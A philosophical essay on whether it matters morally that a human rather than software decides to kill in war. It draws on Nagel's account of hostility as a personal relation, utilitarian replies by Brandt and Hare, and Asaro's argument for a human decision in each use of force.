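# Does It Matter Who Decides to Kill? Recognition, Personal Relations and Autonomous Weapons

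## What does it mean to say that it matters who decides to kill?

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision about each one. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Much of the discussion concerns possible failures, such as attacks on civilians mistaken for soldiers, malfunctions, or a massacre for which nobody can be punished. Some philosophers raise an objection that would apply even if none of this happened. On their relational view, legitimate killing requires a certain relation between a human agent and the person killed, as well as a correct choice of target. The idea goes back to Thomas Nagel's claim in a 1972 essay that hostility is a relation between persons. If the view is right, killing a soldier with an autonomous weapon can wrong him even when the laws of war permit his enemies to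 kill him.

Suppose an artillery gunner is standing alone beside his gun in an empty field. He has been shelling the other side all morning and has not surrendered. An enemy drone fires a missile and kills him instantly. In the officer case, an officer at a console watches him through the drone's camera for several minutes, then selects him as the target and fires. In the software case, she launched the same drone at dawn with a target description, an area to search and a time limit, and is now busy with something else. The software matches the gunner to the description and fires. The missile, the wounds and the military gain are the same in both cases. The gunner cannot tell which case he is in, a point that opponents of the relational view emphasize.

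The pair is invented, but Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, reports a similar comparison by defenders of autonomous weapons. They argue that a Hellfire missile causes the same suffering and death whether it comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter.

Three questions about the gunner's death are easy to confuse: how he died, whether he was a permissible target, and who decided to kill him. The two cases differ only on the third. If poison gas had been used instead of the missile, the killing would have been wrong whoever chose him. If a baker had been in the field instead, the killing would have been wrong however quick it was, and again whoever made the choice. Earlier campaigns against particular weapons, such as gas and blinding lasers, concerned effects, while the campaign against autonomous weapons also concerns process, a contrast drawn in *Ethics and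 autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC says that it matters how people die, and counts the decision process as part of the "how". This is a natural way to talk, but it obscures the one difference between the two cases, so it is better to keep the manner of death separate from who made the decision.

### Acknowledging, choosing and answering

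The relational view contains three requirements, and its defenders lean on them to different degrees.

A human must acknowledge the victim. This recognition means seeing the person one may kill as a person, and attending to what does or does not make it permissible to attack him. If he is a gunner, someone must notice that he is still fighting and that his hands are not in the air, but need not feel affection for him or know his name.

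A human must also decide whether to kill this particular man at this moment. And a human must answer for that decision, which means that others can ask that person to justify the killing and can rightly blame them if it was wrong.

In an imaginary headquarters, three different people could acknowledge the gunner, choose him as a target and answer for his death. An analyst has watched him on video for two days. She knows that he is still fighting, has seen him write letters, and has thought hard about whether her army may attack him. But targeting is not her job and nobody reads her notes, so she acknowledges him without choosing him or answering for his death. A corporal has ninety seconds to pick three map references from a list of forty, and he picks the gunner's because it is near the top. He gives no thought to who the gunner is, but it would be hard to blame him, because his superiors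 falsely assured him that lawyers had checked the list. The colonel in command is asleep. That morning she signed an order accepting responsibility for every strike of the day, knowing how carelessly her staff had drawn up the list, so she answers for the death of someone she neither considered nor picked.

The headquarters as a whole meets all three requirements, though no person in it meets more than one. Armies divide labour, so defenders of the relational view must say whether this is enough. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher of technology Asaro (2012) takes a strict position, on which whoever verifies a target and starts the attack must have time to deliberate, suitable training and adequate information, and must be accountable for the result. Someone in the corporal's position, he writes, may be "no better than an automaton". A looser version would let a chain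 of people jointly supply the relation, but its defenders would have to explain in what sense anyone in the chain stood in a relation to the gunner.

### Humans in, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers describe the human's place in a weapon system in terms of a loop, the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. In the US Air Force version that Asaro cites, the cycle has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Machines can do much of this without making the weapon autonomous. Asaro considers a weapon autonomous if the machine carries out the target or engage step without direct human control.

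With a human in the loop, a person selects the individual target or the specific group, and the weapon attacks only that. The officer case is an example, as is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself towards a target that a human has picked. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person monitors it and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it, as in the software case. These categories come from a Pentagon directive, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. According to the same briefing, American policy does not prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons, contrary to a common belief.

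Supervised weapons are harder to classify because they attack unless somebody objects. An officer who could have stopped an attack but did not has hardly chosen its target, particularly if she is watching six drones at once. The weapon still attacks without a human decision about each target, so it counts as autonomous in the sense given at the start.

In the software case the officer still decided to launch, but her decision was less specific than the one she makes at the console. At the console it amounts to "that man, beside that gun, now", whereas at dawn it amounted to "anyone who fits this description, somewhere in these twenty square kilometres, in the next six hours". The ICRC draws the same contrast with armoured vehicles, and reports the argument that a user who decides in such general terms does not apply her intent to each specific attack. Some philosophers reply that the officer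 still kills the gunner, using an unusually elaborate tool.

There is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The nearest thing to a common wording is in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. The gunner's drone would fall under it. The wording is provisional, and delegates were still debating it at a UN session in September 2026. Two months later, a UN arms conference did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of American and Russian opposition, according to Jurist's legal news report *UN arms conference falls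 short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Landmines show why the wording matters. Whoever lays a mine does not know who will step on it or when, and the ICRC treats mines as a primitive way of delegating the decision to kill. The Pentagon's directive does not apply to them. Sparrow puts them at the simple end of a spectrum that has human beings at the other end, and he reserves "autonomous" for weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom or what they will attack and why. He adds this condition to exclude automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. But even if a definition excludes mines, they resemble autonomous weapons in that they kill people whom nobody picked out.

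### What makes the gunner a lawful target

The gunner is a combatant, someone directly engaged in the armed conflict. A civilian is roughly anyone who is not a combatant. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim at combatants and military objects, but never at civilians.

It can be hard to tell by looking whether someone is a combatant or whether a weapon is in military use. Sparrow points out that in many conflict zones men carry guns as a matter of honour, and that old tanks end up in playgrounds for children to climb on. Civilians can also lose their protection by joining in. Under the ICRC guidance that Asaro discusses, a civilian takes direct part in hostilities if his act is likely to cause military harm (or death or injury to protected people), causes it in a single step, and serves one side against the other. A shopkeeper who shoots a looter keeps his civilian protection, but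 if he buries a bomb in the path of a convoy, soldiers may shoot him while he is doing it. Combatants also keep some protection. Nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and even force against an active enemy must not be needlessly destructive.

Proportionality requires that expected civilian harm not be excessive relative to the military advantage sought. If the gun is in the yard of a clinic instead of the empty field, the gunner is still a combatant, but the strike may be unlawful. That depends on how much his shelling matters to the battle, whether other means would silence the gun, and whether he is likely to be in the open again tomorrow. No fixed formula weighs harm to patients against the destruction of a gun, which is one reason many writers doubt that a programmer could write the rule down.

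On the usual reading of these rules, the software case breaks neither of them, because the field is empty and the man is a combatant. Asaro would dispute this reading, because he thinks that applying distinction includes considering the life at stake as well as sorting people correctly into two groups. The GGE on LAWS draft does not take this position. Under it, states must respect distinction and proportionality, humans remain responsible for their decisions because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and "context-appropriate human judgement and control" must ensure that the weapon's use is lawful. These requirements largely provide for answerability, but they leave open whether anyone has to choose the gunner in particular, or to consider him. One of the listed measures would confine autonomous weapons to military objects, which, on a strict reading, would let the software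 target the gun but not the man. However, the stated purpose of that measure is to reduce the danger to civilians, and it does not address what anyone owes the gunner.

### Objections that better machines would not answer

Many objections to autonomous weapons concern things that machines do badly. In 2016 Sparrow worried that they would confuse a rifle with a folded umbrella, or an unconscious soldier with one lying in ambush. Such objections no longer apply if engineers solve the problem, or if commanders use the weapons only in settings such as anti-submarine warfare, where there are few civilians to hit. The ICRC separates them from objections that don't depend on what the technology can do, and suggests that the latter may be more useful for policy because technological development is hard to predict. Asaro draws the distinction by asking whether a machine could make these decisions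 acceptably well and whether it should make them at all.

A test for sorting one kind from the other comes from Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. Imagine that autonomous weapons would achieve the just aim of a war with the fewest casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops. Any objection that still counts against using them is what these philosophers call deontological. The worry about umbrellas fails this test at once. The relational view passes it, since it never depended on the machine making a mistake, and the software case is a small version of the same exercise, with a perfect shot granted in advance. (Passing the test does not make the view independent of every possible technology. Skerker and colleagues allow that a machine which was a full moral agent could do the acknowledging itself, and then the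 objection would need restating.)

Philosophers call moral thinking "deontological" when it includes constraints. A constraint forbids doing certain things to people even when doing them would lead to a better outcome. Someone concerned only with outcomes would instead choose the action with the best outcome, for instance the one that leads to the fewest deaths.

The relational view proposes a constraint of this sort. Its defenders claim that in the software case someone has treated the gunner in a way that nobody may treat a person, and they need not claim that he suffers or loses more. This also makes the view hard to defend. Skerker and colleagues, who share the aversion to killing by machine and try to find a basis for it, concede that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter significantly, morally, whether a human or a machine kills a combatant. Calling something a constraint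 also doesn't settle how much weight it has, and they don't take a position on whether objections of this kind override the good that the weapons might do. A defender of the relational view could consistently hold that the software case wrongs the gunner, but that saving enough villagers from his shells would justify wronging him.

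## What did Nagel mean by calling hostility a personal relation?

Nagel (1972) wrote *War and Massacre* about Vietnam while American troops were still fighting there. He took apathy about American atrocities as a sign that neither the public nor military policymakers cared much about moral limits on warfare. Those who did defend the limits usually appealed only to law. Nagel wanted to show that some of the limits also have a moral basis that doesn't depend simply on their usefulness.

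Nagel spent little time on the 1968 massacre at My Lai, where American soldiers killed villagers. It served no strategic purpose, so nobody needs an elaborate theory to explain what was wrong with it. He was more interested in atrocities that had a purpose. American forces were bombing, strafing and dropping napalm on villages where they suspected guerrillas were hiding. Most of the reported victims were women and children, and the government called these deaths a regrettable side effect of legitimate attacks.

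Utilitarians judge such attacks by how much good and evil results from them. Absolutists, in Nagel's sense, also want good results, but they accept constraints that no result can override. One of these forbids murder, which Nagel defines as the deliberate killing of harmless people, such as civilians, prisoners and medics. An absolutist thinks it is a mistake even to weigh a massacre against its benefits. Much of this comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who opposed Oxford's award of an honorary degree to Harry Truman because he had ordered the atomic bombings of Japan.

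### What one does to people and what happens to them

An absolute ban on causing innocent deaths would be impossible to obey. If a doctor has enough medicine for only one of two dying patients, one will die whatever she does. Nagel therefore applies the ban to what we do to people. He does not count everything that happens to them as a result as something we have done to them, so on his view the doctor does not kill the patient who goes without medicine.

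Catholic theologians draw a similar line with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone deliberately, as an end or a means, differs morally from causing a death that one foresees as a side effect. Nagel finds the doctrine useful but slippery. If pilots bomb a village of a hundred people because they believe twenty are guerrillas, they seem to be killing the hundred as a means of killing the twenty. But a defender can reply that the pilots bombed the area where the guerrillas were, and that the other eighty died as a side effect. Nagel, who got this rejoinder from the philosopher Rogers Albritton, does not try to refute it. He relies instead on the plainer distinction between what one does to people and what happens to them. He admits that this distinction needs clarifying, but says that in this case the bombers clearly slaughter the villagers.

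Nagel adds that absolutists must avoid murder at all costs, which is different from preventing it at all costs. If they regarded murder as merely the worst of all bad outcomes, they would have to commit one murder to prevent several. They are also not just trying to keep their own hands clean, because murder can dirty someone's hands only if there is already something wrong with it.

### Fighting clean and fighting dirty

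Nagel starts from the observation that war, conflict and aggression are relations between persons. He means that someone who attacks a person needs a reason that lies in that person, not that soldiers know or hate one another. "Hostility is a personal relation," he writes, "and it must be suited to its target." This requirement limits whom one may attack and how.

He finds the same idea in ordinary quarrels. In his example, you are running for office against an unscrupulous demagogue whom you cannot beat by conventional means. You could publish details of his sex life, blackmail him over his wife's alcoholism, flatten his supporters' tyres on election day, stuff the ballot boxes or have him assassinated. Some of these methods are illegal and some might backfire, but Nagel thinks there is a further objection. You oppose the man because of what he would do in office, and these methods have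 nothing to do with that because they only attack him where he happens to be vulnerable.

A dispute with a taxi driver over an excessive fare is a smaller case of the same thing. It is out of place to taunt him about his accent or smear chewing gum on his windscreen, even if he has insulted your religion or emptied your suitcase into the street. (Punching someone who insults you seems less out of place. Nagel's explanation is that in his culture a punch is itself an insult, so convention helps to settle what counts as a fitting response.)

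Nagel traces all these judgements to one principle, that hostility should be directed at its true object. He sets two conditions, directness and relevance. Directness means attacking the people who provoke the hostility, rather than attacking someone else to get at them. Relevance means aiming at what about them provokes it. Taunting the taxi driver about his accent is direct, since he is the person you are arguing with, but not relevant, since his accent has nothing to do with the fare.

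The principle also permits killing. Nagel says that if a man is throwing hand grenades at your position and you fire a machine gun at him, you are treating him as a human being. He admits that this sounds paradoxical, but you are attacking the man who threatens you, because he threatens you. You might also be able to stop him by machine-gunning his wife and children nearby and capturing him while he is distracted. They threaten nobody, so this would use them as mere means. In a footnote, Nagel reports without comment someone's remark that on his view shooting at a person establishes an "I-thou relationship". The phrase is associated with the philosopher Martin Buber, for whom it meant encountering another as a person and not as a thing.

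### Hiroshima, medics and napalm

Nagel regards the bombing of Hiroshima as a larger version of killing the grenade-thrower's family. The city's civilians threatened nobody, so nothing about them made the attack appropriate. He thinks the bombing also failed to respect Japan's government and armed forces. They were a threat, but the Americans struck at them by attacking their compatriots' daily life and survival instead of trying to destroy Japan's military capacity.

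By "innocent" Nagel means currently harmless, so blame has very little to do with who is a proper target. A wicked hairdresser who supports his government's evil policies is innocent, while a conscript who drives a tank towards you with love in his heart is not. The gunner in the field is therefore a proper target for as long as he keeps shelling, however he came to be there. The same test is supposed to apply to people behind the front. Whoever supplies an army with weapons or transport contributes to the threat, so the driver of a munitions truck would seem to be a proper target. It is wrong to attack farmers, because the food they supply meets soldiers' needs as human beings, which they would have whether or not they were fighting.

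Medics are protected for a similar reason. A wounded man's need for treatment is a general human need, and his enemies have no quarrel with his existence as a human being. This protects medics even though shooting them might be efficient, since the men they treat may return to the fight. Nagel extends the point to weapons. Poison, disease and dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, do much more to a man than is necessary to stop him. He says such weapons "attack the men, not the soldiers". He considers the use of napalm an atrocity in any circumstances he can imagine, whoever the target is, because burns are so painful and disfiguring.

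Ordinary bullets also kill the man along with the soldier, which raises an awkward question for Nagel. He acknowledges in a footnote that he is "not at all sure" why people may try to kill those who are trying to kill them, when they could try merely to stop them with force that might also prove fatal. This is a large gap in his account of when hostility suits its target. The account covers the wounded, the medics and the farmers better than it covers the deliberate killing of an active enemy, such as the gunner.

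### Aimed at him as a subject

Later writers on autonomous weapons, including Sparrow, rely on Nagel's explanation of why hostility should have the right object. He thinks the principle rests on some idea of how people should relate to one another, though he finds that idea "difficult to state". Roughly, anything one does to another person on purpose "must be aimed at him as a subject", and one must mean him to take it as a subject too. The act should express an attitude towards the person himself and not only towards the situation, and he should be able to recognize that attitude and see that it is directed at him.

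Nagel does not define "subject". He seems to mean someone with his own point of view, who can take in what others do to him and ask why. Defenders of the relational view usually talk about the attacker's recognition of the victim, but in this passage the victim has to be able to recognize the attacker's attitude to him.

Surgery looks like a counterexample, because an unconscious patient can't recognize anything. Nagel replies that the procedure need not be addressed to the patient. It belongs to a course of treatment that someone can offer him face to face, and that he can accept as a response to his needs. Hostile acts are different, he says, because they are already addressed to a person and don't take their meaning from a wider context. They can express only a limited range of attitudes, which concern what the victim is or does, or what the attacker presumes he is or does.

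If nothing of this kind lies behind it, hostile treatment becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation". The attacker's real target may be someone else, whom he can reach through the victim. Or he may not be hostile to anyone, and may just be taking the easiest path to some goal. Either way, he is operating on the victim without facing or addressing him, and without the personal interaction that surrounds a surgical operation.

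Nagel then tries to explain the absolutist limits by asking what one could say to the victim. A rescuer on a sinking ship could tell the person she abandons that she has to leave him to save the others. A soldier could even tell the man he is bayoneting that only one of them can survive. But nobody could really say to a prisoner that pulling out his fingernails is essential to learning his confederates' names, or to the people of Hiroshima that incinerating them will give their government an incentive to surrender.

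A utilitarian could sincerely say such things if enough was at stake. Nagel grants this but answers that such a speech is really a justification to the world at large, which the victim, as a reasonable man, should appreciate along with everyone else. He thinks that treating someone horribly puts you in a special relation to him, which you may have to defend by pointing to other features of your relation to him. He suggests that utilitarians see themselves as benevolent bureaucrats distributing benefits to countless people, while absolutists see themselves as small beings dealing with others in a large world.

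Although the contrast is attractive, the test is less independent of the condition of relevance than it looks. The bayonet speech seems to be addressed to the soldier because it mentions the threat he poses. If so, asking what one could say to him adds little to that condition.

### Nagel's own doubts

Nagel calls the appeal to justification tentative, says that it "does not take us very far", and adds that the suggestion about special relations needs much more development. He describes the essay as a "somewhat qualified" defence of absolutism. He thinks people should keep to the restrictions unless the utilitarian case for breaking them is "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain", and in that event it may become impossible to keep to them. A weak country facing annihilation might have no choice but to do something terrible, but it would still have no justification for doing it.

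The country would then do wrong whichever course it took. People often get into such positions through their own fault, for example by becoming engaged to two people. Nagel thinks that a blameless person might also end up in one, and he is willing to give up the principle that nobody can have a duty they can't fulfil. He suspects that the two ways of thinking may not fit into any single coherent moral system. A later paper on military ethics, *Jus in Bello and the Sophisticated Utilitarian*, calls his position "qualified absolutism" and describes it as a compatibilist sort of solution, which understates this difficulty.

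In a footnote, Nagel also raises the possibility, without pursuing it, that modern war may be too impersonal and too large to be an acceptable form of hostility between people. Absolutism would then amount to pacifism in practice. However, he is sceptical of an assumption behind this conclusion, that a technology dictates how people use it.

### Can useful rules do the same work?

The issue of *Philosophy and Public Affairs* that carried Nagel's essay also carried two utilitarian treatments of the same subject. Brandt (1972), in *Utilitarianism and the rules of war*, agreed with Nagel that certain acts are out of bounds, and held that rules against them are absolutely binding. But he argued that the rules are justified because accepting and enforcing them contributes importantly to human welfare in the long run, a justification that does not depend on the victim's relation to his attacker.

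Brandt supported this by asking which rules rational and impartial people would choose if they did not know what position they would have in a war. According to Philosoblog's *Brandt, Utilitarianism, and the Rules of War* (2008), a critical summary, he thought such people would accept only rules that let a country use enough force to overpower its enemy, because no country will use less. The blog's main objection is that impartial people need not choose like utilitarians. John Rawls, who made this kind of thought experiment famous, used it to reach different conclusions, and an impartial person could be unwilling to treat a few people badly to increase total welfare.

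Hare (1972), in *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, separated two levels of moral thinking. He argued that people should thoroughly learn general principles, because holding them forms good character and leads to good results. More specific principles can then help with particular cases. Nagel later reviewed Hare's book *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, and described Hare's complaint against "intuitionists", philosophers who base morality on the principles they grew up with and the feelings attached to them. Hare thinks such principles need an outside justification that doesn't rely on moral intuitions.

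The complaint has some force against Nagel's essay. He begins from a common feeling that something is already badly wrong once certain measures are up for discussion, though people who have this feeling often cannot explain it. His later answer to this sort of challenge, as summarized in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), is that people find it almost impossible to regard such restrictions as merely useful inhibitions, even when they are clearly not useful. They believe they have reasons, not just instincts or habits. Nagel describes a real experience, but Hare could reply that a thoroughly taught principle would feel exactly like that, so both theories predict it.

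Brandt and Nagel argued in person at the West Point military academy in May 1980. Their talks on tactical nuclear weapons appear in *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium* (Rains and McRee, 1980). Brandt doubted that anyone could argue convincingly for any rules of nuclear war from a vague principle like respect for persons. He wanted rules that an officer could follow in the heat of combat, such as one in an American field manual that forbade atomic strikes that would cause more than 5% civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. He also insisted that enemy soldiers have as much right to life as American ones, so an army should always try to kill as few of them as its legitimate goal allows.

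So a utilitarian of Brandt's kind would care about the gunner, but would regret his death just as much whether an officer or a program selected him, unless a general practice of letting programs select people had worse effects.

Nagel told the same audience that the moral cost of an act depends on whom one harms and "what your relation to him is", as well as on the amount of suffering. Rains and McRee record that he then put that dispute aside and made a different argument. Each side in a war is usually convinced that it is right. If each may put whatever value it likes on its cause, each can justify almost any method, and it is unclear why a utilitarian should stop at 5%. The rules therefore have to be acceptable to mortal enemies who disagree about everything else. This argument is easier to defend than the passage about subjects, and does not depend on it. Nagel also widened the audience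 for the justification. In 1972 he contrasted justifying an act to its victim with justifying it to the world at large, but at West Point he wanted each side to be able to justify its conduct to itself, its opponent and neutral parties.

The philosopher William Shaw's book *Utilitarianism and the Ethics of War* (2016) gives a thoroughly utilitarian account of the rules of war, though according to its description this runs counter to the trend of recent work.

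### Does the account require a human decider?

Nagel does not discuss weapons that select their own targets. His account might still allow them, depending on which part of it one treats as central.

On one reading, Nagel is concerned with the target. An attack is acceptable if something about the victim makes it appropriate and if its form suits that reason. Skerker and colleagues propose this reading in a footnote, saying that Sparrow may be missing the force of Nagel's argument. As they understand it, an attack respects its victim if it responds to something he chose to do, like becoming a combatant, and disrespects him if it responds to his ethnicity or to his presence in a certain area. They accept that Nagel must have been assuming a human attacker in 1972, but they suggest that a sophisticated machine could also attack only armed personnel and military equipment.

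Most of the essay fits this reading. Nagel condemns the bombing of Hiroshima, the shooting of medics and the use of napalm because of who the victims are, what they are doing and what the weapon does to them, and he does not ask who selected them. The missile that kills the gunner strikes him because he is working a gun, and it is not gratuitously cruel as napalm is, a contrast that Skerker and colleagues also draw. But they are wrong, or at least go beyond the essay, in making the target's choice so important. Nagel's loving conscript is a proper target because he is driving a tank towards people, even though he may have had no choice about being in it.

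On the other reading, an intentional act has to show the attacker's attitude to the person it affects. Software presumably has no attitudes, so it could sort combatants from civilians without error and still not be hostile to anyone. If the program is what attacks the gunner, his death looks very much like what Nagel calls a bureaucratic operation.

But an officer launched the drone, and she is hostile to the people shelling her army because they are shelling it. The question is whether hostility to anyone in the area who fits a description is an attitude to this man. Nagel distinguishes an attitude to the person from one to the situation, and hers is somewhere in between. His remarks on surgery support a strict answer. If hostile acts don't get their meaning from a wider context, perhaps her general hostility at dawn cannot supply the attitude that is missing when the missile is fired. The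 example of the grenade-thrower supports a looser answer, because the soldier who shoots him needs to know only that he is throwing grenades, and a target description could contain that much.

Asking whether the gunner could recognize himself as the object of the attack does not help much. If he must actually do so, the condition rules out every sniper who kills without warning, and it cannot separate the two cases, since the gunner dies instantly in both. If he only has to be able to do so once he knows the facts, he would learn in the software case that his enemies killed him for firing his gun, which is a reason about him, but that nobody had considered him in particular. Nagel does not say whether that matters. The officer at the console could tell him, "You were shelling us." The officer who launched the drone at dawn could say the same, but she would first have to find out who he was.

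The attitude reading therefore requires a human being somewhere, but not one who decides about each target. It would require that only if the attacker also had to direct her attitude at a particular individual during the attack, and Nagel never says this. The reading also relies on the part of the essay he was least confident about. The target reading has the opposite weakness, because it gives almost no role to the passage about subjects, which he offered as an explanation of everything else.

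A human decision would not be sufficient on the attitude reading either. The corporal who picks the gunner's map reference because it is near the top of the list decides that the gunner will die, but has no attitude toward him.

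## Why does Asaro say a human must decide every time?

Neither reading of Nagel's essay requires anybody to decide about the gunner in particular, but Asaro thinks somebody must. He co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with three others in 2009. The treaty he proposed in 2012 would require an informed and considered human decision about the lives at stake "in each and every use of force". This requirement applies to each attack rather than each victim, so an officer who shells a battery of eight men could presumably meet it with one decision, provided she considered all eight lives.

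### From the right to life to a human decision

Asaro does not number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Everyone has a right to life. Killing someone is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and for that a person must have considered the life in question and made an informed decision.
2. In war, distinction and proportionality demand this consideration. They call for judgement about particular situations, so nobody can comply with them merely by sorting people correctly.
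3. Someone with authority to kill may pass it on only to another responsible human being, and must then oversee that person.
4. An autonomous weapon is not a responsible human being.
5. So a human must decide on each use of lethal force, and no level of machine performance can replace that decision.

Asaro's argument depends heavily on what "arbitrary" means. A killing can be arbitrary because there was no good reason for it, as when a guard shoots whichever prisoner is nearest. The gunner's death in the software case is not arbitrary in this way, since he was shelling people. But a judge who convicts by tossing a coin also acts arbitrarily, even if the defendant is guilty, because she never considered whether he was. Asaro needs something like this second sense. Unlike a coin, though, the software fires because the gunner fits a description of lawful targets, so the result depends on the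 facts that make him one. Asaro must therefore also claim that this is not enough to keep the killing from being arbitrary unless a human being considers those facts as reasons, and the other premises have to support that claim.

The premise about judgement matters because the more familiar case for a ban has a weakness. Campaigners often call autonomous weapons unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the weapons become acceptable on this argument once they can tell the difference.

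The same reply applies to Asaro's comparison of the law of war with chess. A computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess forty years later than early enthusiasts had predicted. Asaro says that chess leaves nothing to interpret, while lawyers keep reinterpreting the law and changing it as they do so. This shows that interpreting the law is hard for a machine, but not that a machine must never do it.

Asaro also writes that the values an attacker weighs in judging proportionality are not fixed, and that the judgements themselves partly set them. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, the law professors Anderson and Waxman (2012) describe how a program might handle a case like the gun in the clinic yard. It would estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage, subtract one from the other, and compare the result with some standard of what is excessive. They admit that harm and advantage are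 different kinds of things and that no accepted formula exists for comparing them. If Asaro is right, there is also no correct answer until somebody makes the judgement, so it makes little sense to say that a program finds it more often than officers do. To explain why a program shouldn't set the values itself, he would have to say that human beings should decide what a patient's life is worth against a gun.

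There are no patients in the empty field with the gunner. Asaro writes as if proportionality also weighed the lives of combatants, but on the usual formulation, which Anderson and Waxman give, only harm to civilians counts. So his case for the gunner rests on reading distinction as a duty to consider every life that an attack might end. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* reads it differently. It proposes that an attack in a just war shows basic respect if it is necessary, distinguishes combatants from others, does not target the others and minimizes incidental harm to them. A weapon that behaved like a responsible combatant could meet this standard without considering anything.

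The premise about delegation describes armies fairly well. Authority passes from the commander-in-chief down to the private. A responsible human holds it at each level, and whoever delegates it keeps a duty to supervise. Weapons cannot take a place in this chain because they are neither legal nor moral agents. The Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, a report of one of Asaro's talks, makes the same point.

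But the officer who launched the drone at dawn might deny that she delegated anything and say that she used a weapon and kept her authority and responsibility. Asaro says that we hold people responsible for engaging cruise control or an autopilot. He treats the drone differently because it takes over the decision to kill, but she would say that she made that decision at dawn, in general terms. The premise about delegation doesn't show which of them is right. And if the only thing missing were someone to answer for the death, an army could assign a responsible party in advance. *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (Defense One, 2015) considers this solution but notes that it might be unfair to the person assigned.

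### The comparison with courts

Asaro's argument for ruling out even excellent machines draws mostly on how courts work. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so judges, lawyers and juries have to work out how a general rule fits what happened. As he understands it, due process is essentially the right to have people do this in a publicly accountable way. It is a right to question the rules and whether they should apply in a given case, and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding".

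Suppose a woman breaks a wartime curfew to fetch a doctor for her child. She admits she was out after ten, but wants to tell the court that nobody could have meant the curfew to cover this. If a program convicts everyone who was out after ten, she can't make that argument to anyone, even if the program never gets the time wrong.

A better program might include an exception for medical emergencies, and an even better one might take her explanation into account, but Asaro would reject these too. He holds that human judgement is "constitutive" of a system of justice, meaning that it is part of what makes something a system of justice and not just a way of reaching accurate verdicts. Similarly, a program that could predict every ballot perfectly could identify the winner of an election, but it could not replace the vote, because the point of an election is that the voters choose.

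In 2012 Asaro also made some weaker claims, including that no known algorithm could consider contradictory perspectives and draw insight from them, and that most attempts to automate administrative justice had made it much worse. The claim about algorithms looks much weaker now that language models can set out both sides of a legal dispute, but his claim that justice partly consists of human judgement doesn't depend on it.

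### The gunner gets no hearing

In war, however, nobody gives the gunner a hearing before killing him. He can't question the rule that makes him a target, he has no advocate, and an appeal would come too late. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, objects that the law of war lets combatants kill one another without having to give a reason. Civilians who die in a proportionate attack are unlikely to know the reasoning behind it either. In extreme necessity, an army retreating from an invader may even destroy things its own civilians need to survive, and Saxon finds nothing in the commentary on that rule to suggest that the army must explain itself to them.

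Asaro says his principle is already implicit in the law. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, reads arguments from dignity as claiming moral rights for combatants that the law of war does not contain. Zając's description seems more accurate when it comes to a hearing.

Shooting the gunner also differs from convicting him of a crime. A criminal court decides what someone did and what should happen to him because of it. The gunner may be a blameless conscript, and the reason for attacking him disappears as soon as he surrenders. Self-defence differs from a trial in the same way. If a woman stabs a man who is strangling her, nobody would say she denied him due process.

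Part of the analogy still holds without a hearing. Police often apply for a search warrant without telling the suspect, so he gets no say. The warrant requirement still protects him, because somebody with the power to refuse must look at the grounds for searching his house. One of Asaro's formulations fits this model better than it fits a trial, because it doesn't mention a hearing. He writes that when a state or its agents determine an individual's human rights, the ultimate agents must themselves be human.

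### Planned strikes and split seconds

A planned strike closely resembles a warrant. The staff have a file and some time. One of them can ask whether the man with the radio is directing fire or calling his brother, and whether the attack could wait. She can refuse, and others can review her reasons afterwards.

Refusal matters because the rule of distinction permits a soldier to attack certain people but never requires her to. Software that fires at everyone who fits its description turns this permission into an instruction. Saxon gives the example of Confederate soldiers who declined to counter-attack the weakened Union divisions after the Union assault at Fredericksburg failed in December 1862. One of their officers later explained that they had no appetite for more bloodshed, though an old soldier's memoir is not the best evidence of why an army held back. A programmer could build in some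 restraint, for instance by having the drone spare stragglers, but that would be a policy made before anyone knew who the stragglers were.

Much of the value of such a review comes from catching mistakes, so someone wrongly on the list gains a great deal from it. The gunner, who is rightly on it, gains only the chance that the officer will spare him, and if she was always going to fire, he gains nothing. Asaro would have to say that she owed him the consideration whatever the outcome, as a state owes a trial to a defendant who is plainly guilty. But unlike the defendant, who can take part in his trial, the gunner doesn't know that anyone is considering him.

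Split-second combat is harder to reconcile with Asaro's view. A soldier who turns a corner inside a building, meets an armed enemy and fires within half a second hasn't considered the enemy's life. Asaro says we make allowances for people who decide under duress, but shouldn't confuse those allowances with our ideals. That answer works for an analyst whose superiors rush her through a list of targets, but not for the soldier, who needs no allowances because she did nothing wrong. So a considered decision can't be necessary for every legitimate killing, and Asaro's opening premise is too strong. Heller (2023) objects more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who perceives accurately and reasons calmly, and that no such person exists.

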